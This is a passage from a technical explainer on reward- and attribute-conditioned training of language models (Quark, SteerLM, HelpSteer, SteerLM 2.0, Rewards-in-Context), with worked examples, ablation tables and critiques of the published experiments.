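The protection covers only the text input. Attacks that directly changed the network's internal activations weakened MANCELLE's steering about as much as they weakened other methods' steering. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might use the text to manipulate the features the model predicts for itself, though they expect this to require access to the model's weights.

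MANCELLE-3B is also limited in capability. It answered 35% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 39% for the fine-tuned Pythia and 57% for Qwen. Castillo and colleagues attribute the small gap with Pythia to repeated data, since they trained on the same 54 billion tokens nearly ten times. They repeated the data to reduce the amount of labelling, which took 5–10% of their computing budget. Labelling enough text to avoid repetition would have taken about half as much computation as the pretraining run. The good and bad tokens of 2023 required much less computation, because a small classifier could assign them.

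## Reward tokens refreshed in rounds: Quark

Quark (Quantized Reward Konditioning) relabels its data throughout training, whereas the methods described so far label it once beforehand. It trains a model on the model's own samples, each marked with a reward token for its rank, uses the top token to draw better samples, and then ranks all the samples again. In theory, this repeated selection lets conditional training get past the limit of a single round.

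### The algorithm

Lu and colleagues start from a pretrained model $p_0$, a set of prompts, and a function that scores a response.

1. Build the initial pool. Sample a response to each prompt from $p_0$, score it and store it. Existing text, such as a supervised dataset, can take the place of these samples.
2. Sort the whole pool by reward, across all prompts, and divide it into $K$ equal groups. Each group has its own reward token, from $r_1$ for the worst to $r_K$ for the best.
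3. Train on examples from all groups, with the reward token in front of the prompt.
4. Put $r_K$ in front of every prompt, sample new responses from the current model, score them and add them to the pool.
5. Go back to step 2. After the last round, always use $r_K$ at inference.

The training objective is

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{k}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D^k}\Big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x,r_k)-\beta\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,r_k,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

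where $D^k$ is group $k$ and every group is equally likely to be drawn. The first term is the ordinary conditional training loss with its sign reversed. The second compares the new model with the original at every position, over the entire vocabulary.

The effect of this penalty is easy to work out for a single position. Let $q(v)$ be the frequency with which token $v$ comes next in the requested group. Apart from a constant, the objective at that position is $\sum_v\,[q(v)+\beta p_0(v)]\log p_\theta(v)$, which is highest when

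$$p_\theta(v)=\frac{q(v)+\beta\,p_0(v)}{1+\beta}$$

The ideal model is therefore a weighted average of the group and the original model. With $\beta=0.05$, the value in the toxicity experiments, the original model has a weight of about 5%. If the original model gave a word probability 0.2, the ideal model gives it a probability of about 0.01, even if the word never appears in the top group. A larger $\beta$ should make the text more like the original model's, and Lu and colleagues found that it made the text more fluent and slightly more toxic.

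### Ten samples through two rounds

Suppose the initial pool contains ten responses with invented rewards between 0.10 and 0.90, and $K=5$. Each round trains the model, samples five new responses with token 5, and sorts the enlarged pool. The table lists the rewards in each group.

| Token | Initial pool | After round 1 | After round 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.80, 0.90 | 0.90, 0.92, 0.95 | 0.94, 0.95, 0.96, 0.98 |
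| 4 | 0.60, 0.70 | 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 | 0.85, 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 | 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.30, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 | 0.45, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35 |

The response with reward 0.80 starts with token 5 because it is among the best in the initial pool. Its text and reward stay the same, but it drops to token 4 after one round and token 3 after two because the new samples include better responses.

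The model improves because token 5 represents a higher reward after each round of sorting. Given token 5, the model writes responses about as good as the current top group, and some are better by chance. Sorting moves the better ones into the top group and pushes weaker ones out, which raises the group's average reward from 0.85 to 0.92 and then to 0.96. With a fixed cut-off at 0.80, the final top group would contain ten responses with an average reward of 0.90.

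The drawback is that a token has no fixed meaning. A user can ask for the best text the model has learned to write, but not for a particular level of toxicity. The meaning of the bottom token also changes, as its group's average in the example rises from 0.15 to 0.24. Lu and colleagues saw the same pattern in training, where toxicity fell over time for all five tokens. It was always highest for the bottom token, so they suggest erasing the low tokens before releasing a model.

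### Ablations on toxicity

In the main experiment, Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large (774 million parameters) on 85,000 prompts chosen because they tend to provoke toxic continuations. The reward came from the Perspective API, Google's service for rating the toxicity of comments. Training took 8,000 updates of 128 examples each, with 16 rounds of sampling. The resulting model was less toxic than one trained with PPO. Lu and colleagues then varied the parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered.

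In the table, toxicity is the highest score among 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over prompts. It was 0.527 for the original GPT-2 on a separate set of test prompts. Perplexity is computed with a larger GPT-2 model, and the last column is the number of distinct three-word sequences divided by the length of the text.

| New responses sampled with | Groups used in training | Toxicity | Perplexity | Distinct sequences |
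| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top token | All | 0.194 | 12.7 | 0.83 |
| Random token | All | 0.286 | 12.4 | 0.84 |
| Original model | All | 0.291 | 12.5 | 0.80 |
| Top token | Best only | 0.115 | 21.9 | 0.66 |
| No token | Best only | 0.263 | 14.2 | 0.77 |

When all the samples come from the original model, Quark reduces to ordinary conditional training on a ranked pool. That alone lowered toxicity from about 0.53 to 0.29, and sampling with the top token lowered it to 0.19. The extra rounds matter more for rare failures. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25 was 52% for GPT-2, 18.3% with samples from the original model and 3.5% with the full method. Sampling with random tokens was hardly better than sampling from the original model, so new samples help mainly when they are generated with the top token.

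Training only on the best group gave the lowest toxicity, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9, and the number of distinct word pairs relative to length fell from 0.79 to 0.43. Lu and colleagues think the model overfitted to the few responses in the top group. Training on the other groups as well seems to have kept the model's language varied.

The last row of the table is harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues take it as evidence that the control token is useful, since toxicity was 0.263 without a token and 0.194 with the full method. But the version without a token was also trained on the best group only, so the fairer comparison is with the other version trained that way, which scored 0.115. A token that never varies carries no information, so these two versions should behave alike. The gap between them is larger than the other changes in the table would suggest, and the paper does not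 explain it. Lu and colleagues also ran too few random seeds to give error bars.

The Quark paper also tested different numbers of groups and sampling rounds. More groups lowered toxicity but made the language slightly worse, as expected when the top group is smaller. More frequent sampling, with the same number of updates, lowered toxicity and made the text more diverse. The paper tried between 1 and 16 rounds and settled on 16, so even more frequent sampling might have worked better.

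The KL penalty had only a small effect. Toxicity was between 0.192 and 0.194 with the exact penalty, an approximate one and none, while perplexity was 12.7, 13.9 and 13.3 respectively. The approximate penalty is $\log p_0(y_t)-\log p_\theta(y_t)$, computed only for the sampled token. Lu and colleagues suspect that this estimate is too noisy, but there may be a simpler reason. If the estimate goes directly into the loss, training can lower it only by raising $p_\theta(y_t)$, which the likelihood term already does, so it doesn't keep the new model close to the original. PPO avoids this problem by adding the same quantity, multiplied by $\beta$, to the reward, which lowers the reward for any token that the new model makes more likely than the original did.

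In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) repeated the toxicity experiment with words in place of reward tokens and found the penalty more important. They report that it helped keep the model from learning to write harmless gibberish. Their loss also rewarded randomness in the output, which may be why their model had to be kept closer to the original model. They later dropped the penalty without losing fluency in summarization and dialogue, where training started from a fine-tuned model.

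### Repetition

Small language models often get stuck in loops. When a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia continued an article about an air force officer, it had him promoted to lieutenant colonel in 1951 and again every year into the 1960s. Lu and colleagues used Quark to reduce this, with $K=8$ and a reward that falls as more two-, three- and four-word sequences repeat:

$$r(y)=\prod_{n=2}^{4}\frac{\text{distinct } n\text{-word sequences in } y}{\text{all } n\text{-word sequences in } y}$$

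Loops are most common when the model always picks the most likely next token. Lu and colleagues therefore generated half of the pool this way and half by random sampling, to include both repetitive and varied text.

The Quark paper compares the method with unlikelihood training, which adds a term $-\log(1-p_\theta(c))$ to the loss for each unwanted token $c$, such as one that would repeat earlier text. People rated each method's continuations from 1 to 5.

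| Training | Repeated word pairs | Fluency | Coherence | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.2% | 1.89 | 2.55 | 1.96 |
| Quark | 39.9% | 2.75 | 3.20 | 2.77 |
| Unlikelihood | 24.1% | 2.90 | 3.19 | 3.00 |
| Quark with unlikelihood | 18.8% | 3.92 | 4.04 | 3.87 |

Unlikelihood training alone beat Quark alone, except in coherence, where they tied. This makes sense because the unlikelihood loss penalizes the exact token that causes a repetition. Quark labels a whole passage with one of eight reward tokens, so the model has to learn from many passages what the bad ones have in common.

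The combination did much better than either method alone and came close to the real Wikipedia text, which scored 4.07 overall. The two signals seem complementary, since unlikelihood acts on single words and Quark favors passages with little repetition overall. Some of the gain may come from longer training, since the Quark models started from the fine-tuned model and were trained for another 60,000 updates. Raters agreed only moderately, but the combined model's overall lead of 0.87 points over unlikelihood alone is large.

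### What the model inherits from its scorer

Quark raises whatever the scorer measures. The repetition reward does not measure factual accuracy, and in the combined model's account of the officer's life, he marries in 1963, ten years after his death in 1953.

The Perspective API defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Lu and colleagues used it as both the reward and the main measure of success, so toxicity that the API misses would affect neither. They acknowledge that their models inherit its social biases. They also asked people to compare single continuations from Quark and GPT-2. Raters judged Quark's less toxic in 21% of comparisons and GPT-2's less toxic in 7%, with no difference in the rest. People therefore noticed the improvement, but it is much less visible in a typical continuation than in the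 worst of 25.

The scorer can also change after training. Lu and colleagues queried the API in the first half of 2022. When Abadal Lloret and colleagues used it in late 2023 to score text from a trained Quark model, toxicity on the test prompts was 0.148 instead of the published 0.196. That difference is about half the gain from sampling with the top token, so a toxicity score from one year is a poor baseline for a method tested in another.

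### Ties, pooled prompts and stale samples

Ranking works badly when many responses have the same reward. Suppose the reward is 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 otherwise, and 60% of the pool passes. With five groups, tokens 3, 4 and 5 all mark passing programs, so a request for 5 is no better than a request for 3. If the sort leaves equal rewards in the order they arrived, the top token just marks the most recently sampled passing programs. A developer could use only two tokens, for pass and fail, but then their meaning is fixed and sorting again does not raise the standard.

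Even without ties, the groups are coarse. In the ten-sample example, samples with rewards of 0.94 and 0.98 both end up in the final top group, so they get the same token. Dividing the pool more finely would separate them but leave fewer examples for each token.

Another weakness is that Quark ranks responses to different prompts together, so the top group can fill up with responses to easy prompts. Abadal Lloret and colleagues found this problem when they applied Quark to summaries of Reddit posts, and they call ranking within each prompt "crucial for training". They sampled 96 summaries per post, ranked them, and trained on ten, two from each fifth of the ranking. The extra sampling added little time, since generating nearly 200,000 summaries took about ten minutes on eight consumer graphics cards, while training took three to four hours on two much more powerful ones.

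Old responses also stay in the pool, which slows selection. Suppose that training fits the pool perfectly, all responses answer one prompt, and each round adds as many responses as the initial pool contained, $N$. After the first round of training, conditioning on the top token yields responses from the best 20% of the original distribution. The pool then grows to $2N$ responses, of which $0.2N$ old ones and $N$ new ones fall in this range. The new top group holds $0.4N$ responses, the best third of those in the range, so it covers the best 6.7% of the original distribution. Discarding the old responses would have narrowed it to the best 4%.

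Continuing in this way, the share of the original distribution that the top token selects after $n$ rounds is

$$\frac{n!\;4!}{(n+4)!}$$

which is one response in 4,845 after 16 rounds. Without the old samples it would be one in $5^{16}$, or about 150 billion. No real model could follow such extreme selection, so the slower pace is not necessarily a disadvantage. The old samples also keep truly bad text in the low groups. A pool of only recent samples would soon contain mostly good responses, and the bottom token would mark text that is only slightly worse than the rest.

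### Successors since 2023

*STEER* (Hallinan, Brahman and colleagues, 2023), one of several follow-ups from the same research group, trained a model to rewrite text in any of 11 styles, such as Shakespeare or song lyrics. The initial model could only paraphrase and almost never produced the wanted style, so ranking its own samples would have left little useful to select. Hallinan and colleagues therefore filled the first pool with 2.2 million examples, generated by using models trained on each style to guide the paraphraser. They trained on this pool before they began sampling from the model.

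They also replaced the single reward token with three, for style, fluency and similarity of meaning. With a single token for the product of the three scores, a fluent, accurate paraphrase with little style ($0.3\times1\times1$) gets the same token as a stylish but clumsy and inaccurate one ($1\times0.5\times0.6$). Three tokens raised the average product from 19.9 to 27.4 on a scale of 100, and all three scores improved.

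*Inference-Time Policy Adapters (IPA)* (Lu, Brahman and colleagues, 2023) used Quark to steer models too large or too closed to fine-tune. Only a small adapter model was trained, and at each step its next-token probabilities were multiplied by those of the large model. With an adapter the size of GPT-2 large, GPT-3 used a list of keywords in the required order 88.5% of the time, compared with 37.0% with instructions alone. Adapters could also be trained with PPO instead of Quark, which made the output slightly less toxic (0.125 against 0.138). Both scores were lower than the original Quark model's 0.196, but that score dates from 2022, so changes in the Perspective API may explain part of the difference.

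The rewards in these two projects came from automatic measures and classifiers. Abadal Lloret and colleagues instead used a reward model trained on people's comparisons of summaries, and a larger language model, GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters. Ten rounds of Quark raised the average reward from 2.89 to 3.52, above the 3.38 of a PPO model. Quark can therefore optimize a reward learned from human preferences, but GPT-4 preferred its summaries to the PPO model's in only 36% of comparisons.

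More recent work has kept the ranking and dropped the tokens. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use a response's rank as the reward in a method that resembles DPO but learns from individual scores instead of pairs. Ranks make one calculation much easier. If there are no ties, the rank $u$ of a response among the original model's responses to the same prompt is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The constant $Z(x)$ in the exponential tilt, which is normally intractable, is then the same for every prompt:

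$$Z=\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du=\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)$$

*Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a quantile instead of the mean as the baseline in reinforcement learning for reasoning. The method does not give the model a label to condition on.

No published work appears to use Quark's full loop on a model with more than 6 billion trained parameters, or to train a commercial chat model. One likely reason is that much recent reinforcement learning scores answers only as right or wrong, which produces many ties, and reward quantiles handle ties badly.

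## Several attributes at once: SteerLM and requested trade-offs

Training on a single reward fixes the balance between humor, detail and caution before anyone uses the model. If the training labels list these attributes separately, the user can choose the balance at inference, asking for a funny answer in one conversation and a sober one in the next. Earlier dialogue models mostly controlled one attribute in a narrow task. Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA designed SteerLM to control several attributes at once in general conversation, including requests for code, plans and poems.

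### SteerLM's four steps

The initial labels come from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which volunteers rated each response on 13 properties. Dong and colleagues kept seven of these properties and converted each rating from a 0–1 scale to a whole number from 0 to 9. The method has four steps.

1. Train an attribute prediction model, which reads a prompt and a response and writes the seven values.
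2. Label all the training conversations with this model, including datasets that nobody has rated.
3. Train a second model to write the response, given the prompt and the values. This is attribute-conditioned SFT.
4. Request top-quality responses from the second model, label them with the prediction model, and train on the results.

Steps 1 and 3 use the same parts in a different order. In the strings below, the question and answer are invented, the label is an example from Dong and colleagues, and the bars replace the special tokens that separate the parts.

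```
Step 1: Why does ice float? | It is less dense than water. It also never learned to dive. | quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9,creativity:0,violence:0,helpfulness:5,not_appropriate:0

Step 3: Why does ice float? | quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9,creativity:0,violence:0,helpfulness:5,not_appropriate:0 | It is less dense than water. It also never learned to dive.
```

The loss always covers the last part of the string. With $c$ for the label, the two losses are

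$$L_1=-\sum_t\log P_\theta(c_t\mid x,y,c_{<t})\qquad\qquad L_3=-\sum_t\log \pi_\phi(y_t\mid x,c,y_{<t})$$

Both are ordinary next-token losses, so a developer who can run SFT can run the whole method.

Step 2 replaces the human ratings even where they exist, because two people could rate the same response very differently. Some volunteers gave top marks more readily than others, and some misread the instructions. The prediction model applies one standard to every response. Dong and colleagues also used it to label HH-RLHF, a set of 349,000 conversations from Anthropic that had no attribute ratings and was seven times the size of Open Assistant.

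For step 4, SteerLM listed every combination of attribute values in the training data that included quality 9, picked combinations at random, and sampled several responses to each prompt. The prediction model then labelled each response with its attribute values. A response that was requested at quality 9 but scored 6 became a training example for quality 6. This is close to one round of Quark, except that the values are on a fixed scale and the pool is not sorted again.

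### What each step added

Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a 43-billion-parameter NVIDIA model in this way and compared its answers to 80 questions with those of ChatGPT-3.5. They requested 9 for quality and helpfulness and 0 for the other attributes. GPT-4 received both answers to each question and scored each from 1 to 10. The table shows the total scores, averaged over both orders of presentation, and the ratio between them.

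| Training | Model's total | ChatGPT-3.5's total | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of Open Assistant, no labels | 528.5 | 663.5 | 79.7% |
| Human labels added | 619.5 | 644.0 | 96.2% |
| Only the 3,400 samples that people rated highest for quality | 634.8 | 646.8 | 98.1% |
| Predicted labels | 649.8 | 632.5 | 102.7% |
| HH-RLHF and a small identity dataset added | 646.0 | 623.3 | 103.7% |
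| Bootstrapping added | 655.8 | 629.3 | 104.2% |

Adding human labels accounts for two thirds of the total improvement, but training on only the 3,400 best samples, about 7% of the data, did slightly better. Those samples all have the same quality rating, so the model can't learn anything from that part of the label, and the result essentially reflects filtering. Filtering by human ratings was therefore at least as good as labelling with them.

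Predicted labels raised the ratio to 102.7%, apparently on the full dataset. Dong and colleagues credit the cleaner labels, and also argue that SteerLM benefits from training on weak responses as well as strong ones. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because they did not report a model trained only on the responses that the prediction model rated highest. Such a model might have improved just as much.

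The last two steps added little. When HH-RLHF was added to the training data, the model's own total fell from 649.8 to 646.0, and the ratio rose only because GPT-4 gave ChatGPT-3.5's answers lower scores in that comparison. Dong and colleagues report that repeating the evaluation on the same answers changes the ratio by only 0.2 points. That figure reflects the judge's inconsistency but not how much the ratio would vary with a different set of 80 questions, so differences of 0.5 or 1 point could easily be due to chance.

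GPT-4 also tends to favor longer answers with more varied words. SteerLM's answers averaged 1,906 characters and ChatGPT-3.5's 1,193. To check for this bias, Dong and colleagues had 12 volunteers rank the answers of three models. SteerLM's expected win rate against ChatGPT-3.5 was 66% with GPT-4 as judge and 59% with people. Against Guanaco 65B, an open model whose answers averaged 1,648 characters, it was about 60% with GPT-4 and 59% with people. The difference between GPT-4 and people is larger for the opponent with shorter answers, as one would expect if GPT-4 favors longer answers. Dong and colleagues conclude that the bias is slight, but they compare SteerLM's lead over Guanaco in one test with its lead over ChatGPT-3.5 in the other. The confidence intervals are too wide to show how large the bias is.

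### HelpSteer's attributes

Some of Open Assistant's attributes have little to do with whether an answer is helpful. With humor set to 9, SteerLM responded to "Tell me a joke" with a joke, but at 6 or below it replied that it didn't know any. That reply may be suitable for a bank's chatbot, but it probably doesn't help the user. In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) collected new ratings for attributes that they expected to matter in most conversations.

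They generated four responses to each of about 10,000 prompts, and around 200 trained raters scored the responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes. Raters scored each response on its own, so the work grows in proportion to the number of responses. If they compared every pair instead, the work would grow much faster, from 6 comparisons for four responses to 36 for nine.

Wang and colleagues then trained Llama 2 70B with these five attributes and four from Open Assistant. The resulting model scored 7.54 out of 10 on MT-bench. The last column of the table gives the score after they removed one attribute from the labels and retrained.

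| Attribute | What raters judged | MT-bench without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | Overall usefulness | 7.17 |
| Correctness | Freedom from errors, and coverage of everything the prompt asked for | 6.92 |
| Coherence | Clarity and consistency, without repetition | 7.13 |
| Complexity | From words a child understands to expert language | 7.12 |
| Verbosity | From terse to detailed | 7.07 |

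Removing all five lowered the score to 6.90, while removing the Open Assistant attributes instead lowered it only to 7.36. A model with no labels scored 6.29. Removing correctness alone lowered the score almost as much as removing all five. Without the correctness attribute, the model also wrote in more complex language, so its answers may have sounded more expert but been less reliable.

Wang and colleagues interpret the experiment as evidence that the model uses each attribute to control the matching property. The evidence is convincing for complexity and verbosity, since removing the complexity label gave the simplest answers of the five versions and removing the verbosity label gave the shortest. It is less convincing for correctness, because removing the correctness label lowered the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, less than removing the verbosity label did.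 The score fell from 0.561 to 0.547 without the correctness label and to 0.522 without the verbosity label.

Changing the requested verbosity increased the average response length from 422 to 1,125 characters. Raising the requested complexity had a much smaller effect, increasing the estimated reading level only from grade 8.5 to grade 9.1.

### From written values to a regression model

The HelpSteer project also changed the attribute prediction model. The original SteerLM predictor writes its values as text and always picks the most likely digit. Wang and colleagues instead added a small output layer to Llama 2 13B that computes a number for each attribute, and found that this worked better.

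One probable reason is that a regression model can predict a value between two ratings. Suppose 40% of raters would give a response 9 and the rest would split equally among 5, 6 and 7. A model that writes the most likely digit gives 9. A regression model trained to minimize squared error gives the average, 7.2, so it is less likely to rate a disputed response as excellent. Squared error also penalizes a prediction of 8 only slightly when the rating is 9, whereas the next-token loss has no built-in measure of 8 being closer to 9 than 2 is.

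Wang and colleagues dropped the bootstrapping step because it gave minimal gains. NVIDIA's *Model Alignment by SteerLM Method*, a tutorial for developers, leaves it out too. In both versions, a regression model labels the data, and the language model then goes through one round of attribute-conditioned SFT.

### SteerLM 2.0: checking the output against the request

Neither version directly trains the model to make its output match the request. Bootstrapping scores the model's own responses, but a response that doesn't match the request only gets a new label, and nothing directly lowers its probability under the requested label. If a model asked for helpfulness 4 gives half of its probability to mediocre responses, the loss reflects this only indirectly, because less probability is left for the responses in the dataset. Wang and colleagues proposed SteerLM 2.0 in the HelpSteer2 paper of June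 2024 to correct this.

The target is the exact conditional distribution, which is proportional to $p(y\mid x)\,p(c\mid x,y)$. An ordinary SFT model supplies the first factor. The second is the probability that the response earns the requested label, but the regression model only gives a score, such as 3.0. Wang and colleagues turn the score into probabilities with a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions over the range from 0 to 1. They rescale the score to a number $r$ in that range and set

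$$\alpha=24r,\qquad \beta=24-\alpha$$

The mean of this distribution is $r$, and the total of 24 makes its spread match that of the training data. They then divide the range into bins, one for each rating, and take the probability in the requested bin.

If the five ratings have equal bins, a score of 3.0 becomes $r=0.75$, with $\alpha=18$ and $\beta=6$. The response then has a 64% chance of a rating of 3, a 31% chance of a 4, and a 5% chance of a rating below 3. The chance of a 4 rises to 87% for a score of 3.5 and falls to 0.06% for a score of 2.0.

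SteerLM 2.0 trains a model $\pi_\theta$ to minimize its KL divergence from the target, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. If the developer could sample from the target, this would be plain SFT on those samples. Instead, the developer draws $n$ responses from the first SteerLM model, $\pi_0$, and corrects for the difference with importance weights:

$$w_i=\frac{p(y_i\mid x)\,p(c\mid x,y_i)}{\pi_0(y_i\mid x,c)},\qquad \bar w_i=\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

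A response gets a large weight if the target makes it more probable than $\pi_0$ does. Training with these weights alone would still raise the probability of every sample, only by different amounts. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a baseline, computed from the model under training:

$$b_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,c)}{\pi_0(y_i\mid x,c)},\qquad \bar b_i=\frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}$$

$$\nabla_\theta L=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\bar w_i-\bar b_i)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,c)$$

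The average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over a model's own output is zero, so subtracting the baseline reduces the noise in the update without changing its average.

As an example, we take four responses to one prompt and request helpfulness 4. We assume that $\pi_0$ ignores the label on this prompt, so $\pi_0(y\mid x,c)=p(y\mid x)$ and the weight reduces to the chance that the response gets a 4. At the start of training, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_0$, so the baseline is $1/4$ for every response.

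| Predicted score | Chance of a 4 | $\bar w_i$ | $\bar b_i$ | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 | 87% | 0.72 | 0.25 | +0.47 |
| 3.0 | 31% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 2.5 | 2.7% | 0.02 | 0.25 | −0.23 |
| 2.0 | 0.06% | 0.00 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The update makes the best response more probable under this label, leaves the second-best unchanged and makes the two worst less probable. Plain SFT on the same four samples would have made all four more probable. If $\pi_0$ already followed the label perfectly, the weights would all be equal and the update would be zero. Training corrects only the gap between the requested and actual behavior, and it stops when $\bar b_i$ matches $\bar w_i$. Wang and colleagues show that the update is the gradient of the KL divergence between these two sets of weights, which developers can monitor.

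SteerLM 2.0 has therefore lost much of the original's simplicity. Like PPO, it samples responses, scores them, and lowers the probability of the bad ones. It also needs the probabilities of each response under three models. The weights can become unstable for long responses, because they depend on the probability of the whole text. If $p$ and $\pi_0$ differ by 0.02 nats per token in the same direction, the weight of a 300-token response changes by a factor of $e^6$, or about 400. That is far larger than the factor of 2.8 between an 87% and a 31% chance of a 4.

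Wang and colleagues ran two rounds of SteerLM 2.0 on Llama 3 70B, with 20,000 prompts and ten samples per prompt. The MT-bench score rose from 8.17 with the original method to 8.28, while scores on other benchmarks stayed about the same or fell slightly. These benchmarks measure quality, not how closely the output matches the request, which SteerLM 2.0 was designed to improve. Training also used only one request, with 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence and 2 for complexity and verbosity, so the results don't show how well the method works for other combinations.

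The same experiments also suggest that labels help less when most of the responses are already good, since the labels then have less to distinguish. On Open Assistant, where quality varies widely, the original SteerLM scored 7.44 on MT-bench, compared with 6.75 for plain SFT. On a newer dataset, written mostly by one strong model, it scored 8.17, compared with 7.96 for plain SFT.

Abadal Lloret and colleagues had less success when they tried to reproduce SteerLM for dialogue. Their model drifted far from the SFT model, and its text had very high perplexity. They obtained and labelled their data differently from the original, so their implementation may be at fault. Still, the result shows that a fixed set of labelled responses doesn't by itself guarantee fluent output.

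### Rewards-in-Context: labels near the best trade-offs

SteerLM lets a user request any combination of attribute values, but users rarely know which combinations are possible. A dangerous question, for example, may have no answer that is both perfectly harmless and perfectly helpful. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) concentrated on requests near the Pareto front, the set of outcomes where no reward can increase without another falling.

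Their labels are scores from several reward models. They rescale each score to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the dataset, round it to one decimal place, and write the numbers after the prompt. The first stage of training is conditional SFT on all the data, as in SteerLM.

The difficulty is that ordinary data contain few examples near the front. If two rewards were independent, only 1% of responses would be in the top tenth for both, and the share is smaller when the rewards conflict. Yang and colleagues therefore add an online stage:

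1. Pick prompts from the training set. For each one, request the maximum for every reward except one, and a random value for that one.
2. Generate a response and score it with the reward models.
3. Discard the response if it falls below a threshold on every reward. The threshold is the 70th percentile of each.
4. Train on the remaining responses, labelled with the rewards they achieved, together with original data filtered in the same way.

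The filter is lenient because a response needs to be in the top 30% for only one reward. With two independent rewards, it would keep 51% of an unselected set of responses. A very helpful but harmful answer can pass, though its label includes the low harmlessness score.

At inference, users give weights instead of rewards. A user who cares mostly about helpfulness might choose 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness. The simplest way to convert weights into rewards is linear, so that a weight of 0.7 becomes a request for a reward 70% of the way from the lowest in the data to the highest. This works badly because equal weights become requests for middling rewards on both attributes, even if the model could do better on both at once.

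Yang and colleagues derive a better conversion from an optimization problem. Let $z_i$ be reward $i$ on a scale from 0 to 1. They maximize the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i z_i$ on the assumption that the achievable combinations satisfy $\lVert z\rVert_p\le1$. For $p=2$ and two rewards, the front is then a quarter circle, and the best point lies in the direction of the weights, $z_i=w_i/\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}$. For $p=\infty$, the front is the corner of a square, where both rewards reach their maximum together. Strictly, the weights would then have no effect at all, so Yang and colleagues use a rule that keeps some control:

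$$R_i=\begin{cases} r_i^{\max} & \text{if } w_i\ge 1/N\\[2pt] r_i^{\min}+N w_i\,(r_i^{\max}-r_i^{\min}) & \text{if } w_i<1/N\end{cases}$$

where $R_i$ is the requested reward and $N$ is the number of rewards. The table shows the requests that each conversion produces if both rewards range from −2 to 2.

| Weights (helpful, harmless) | Linear | $p=2$ | $p=\infty$ rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.8, 0.8 | 2.0, 2.0 |
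| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.8, −0.8 | 1.7, −0.4 | 2.0, 0.4 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 1.6, −1.6 | 2.0, −1.6 | 2.0, −1.2 |

In the experiments, both nonlinear conversions beat the linear one and performed almost identically to each other, which is surprising given how different their requests are. The model may be unable to achieve rewards much above the $p=2$ request, so asking for 2.0 instead of 0.8 would have little effect. The conversions also assume that achieved rewards rise in a straight line with requested ones, which is only roughly true.

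Yang and colleagues compared Rewards-in-Context with two alternatives on Llama 2 7B. One trains a separate PPO model for each set of weights, using the weighted sum of the rewards as its reward. The other, Rewarded Soups, trains one PPO model per reward and averages their parameters according to the user's weights. Rewards-in-Context achieved better trade-offs than both for chat answers and summaries of Reddit posts. Its first stage alone gave reasonable trade-offs, and the online stage improved them.

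The comparison has two weaknesses. The same reward models supplied the labels and scored the final responses, so the scores would not reveal errors in those models. Rewards-in-Context also started from the base model, which scored well on faithfulness to the source in summarization, while both alternatives started from an SFT model that had become less faithful. Part of its advantage on summaries may come from this difference in starting point.

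How much computation Rewards-in-Context saves depends on how many trade-offs a developer needs. Training PPO for five sets of weights took 1,477 GPU hours and Rewarded Soups took 623. Rewards-in-Context with two online rounds took 153, about a tenth of the PPO total. A single PPO run took about 295 GPU hours, so a developer who needs only one fixed trade-off would save about half.

### Preference pairs and weights as inputs

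Labels in the prompt can also be combined with preference training. *Controllable Preference Optimization* (2024) first uses conditional SFT with labels such as "Helpfulness: 5", then applies a version of DPO that takes the requested values into account. In principle, the same pair of responses can then be ranked differently for different requests, with a blunt answer preferred under one label and rejected under another. Conditional SFT alone only trains the model to imitate the example responses for each label.

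Conditional Language Policy, which Kaiwen Wang, Kidambi and colleagues published in 2024, takes the user's reward weights directly as input, so users do not need to know which rewards are achievable and nobody has to convert weights into requests. According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), this method injects the weights into the model's attention layers, while Rewards-in-Context writes rewards in the prompt.

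The disadvantage is that weights cannot serve as labels for existing text. A response can be scored for helpfulness and harmlessness, but a reader can't tell from it how much its writer cared about each. A developer who wants the model to respond to weights therefore has to optimize the weighted reward during training, and loses the main convenience of conditional SFT, where any scored response is already a valid example.

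### Attribute labels in 2025 and 2026

Recent research uses attribute-conditioned SFT mainly as a baseline. For example, Castillo and colleagues compared a SteerLM-style version of Pythia with MANCELLE. The SteerLM-style version steered less strongly than the version given a plain instruction, but they note that their comparison favors the instruction version, so the result does not establish which format steers more strongly.

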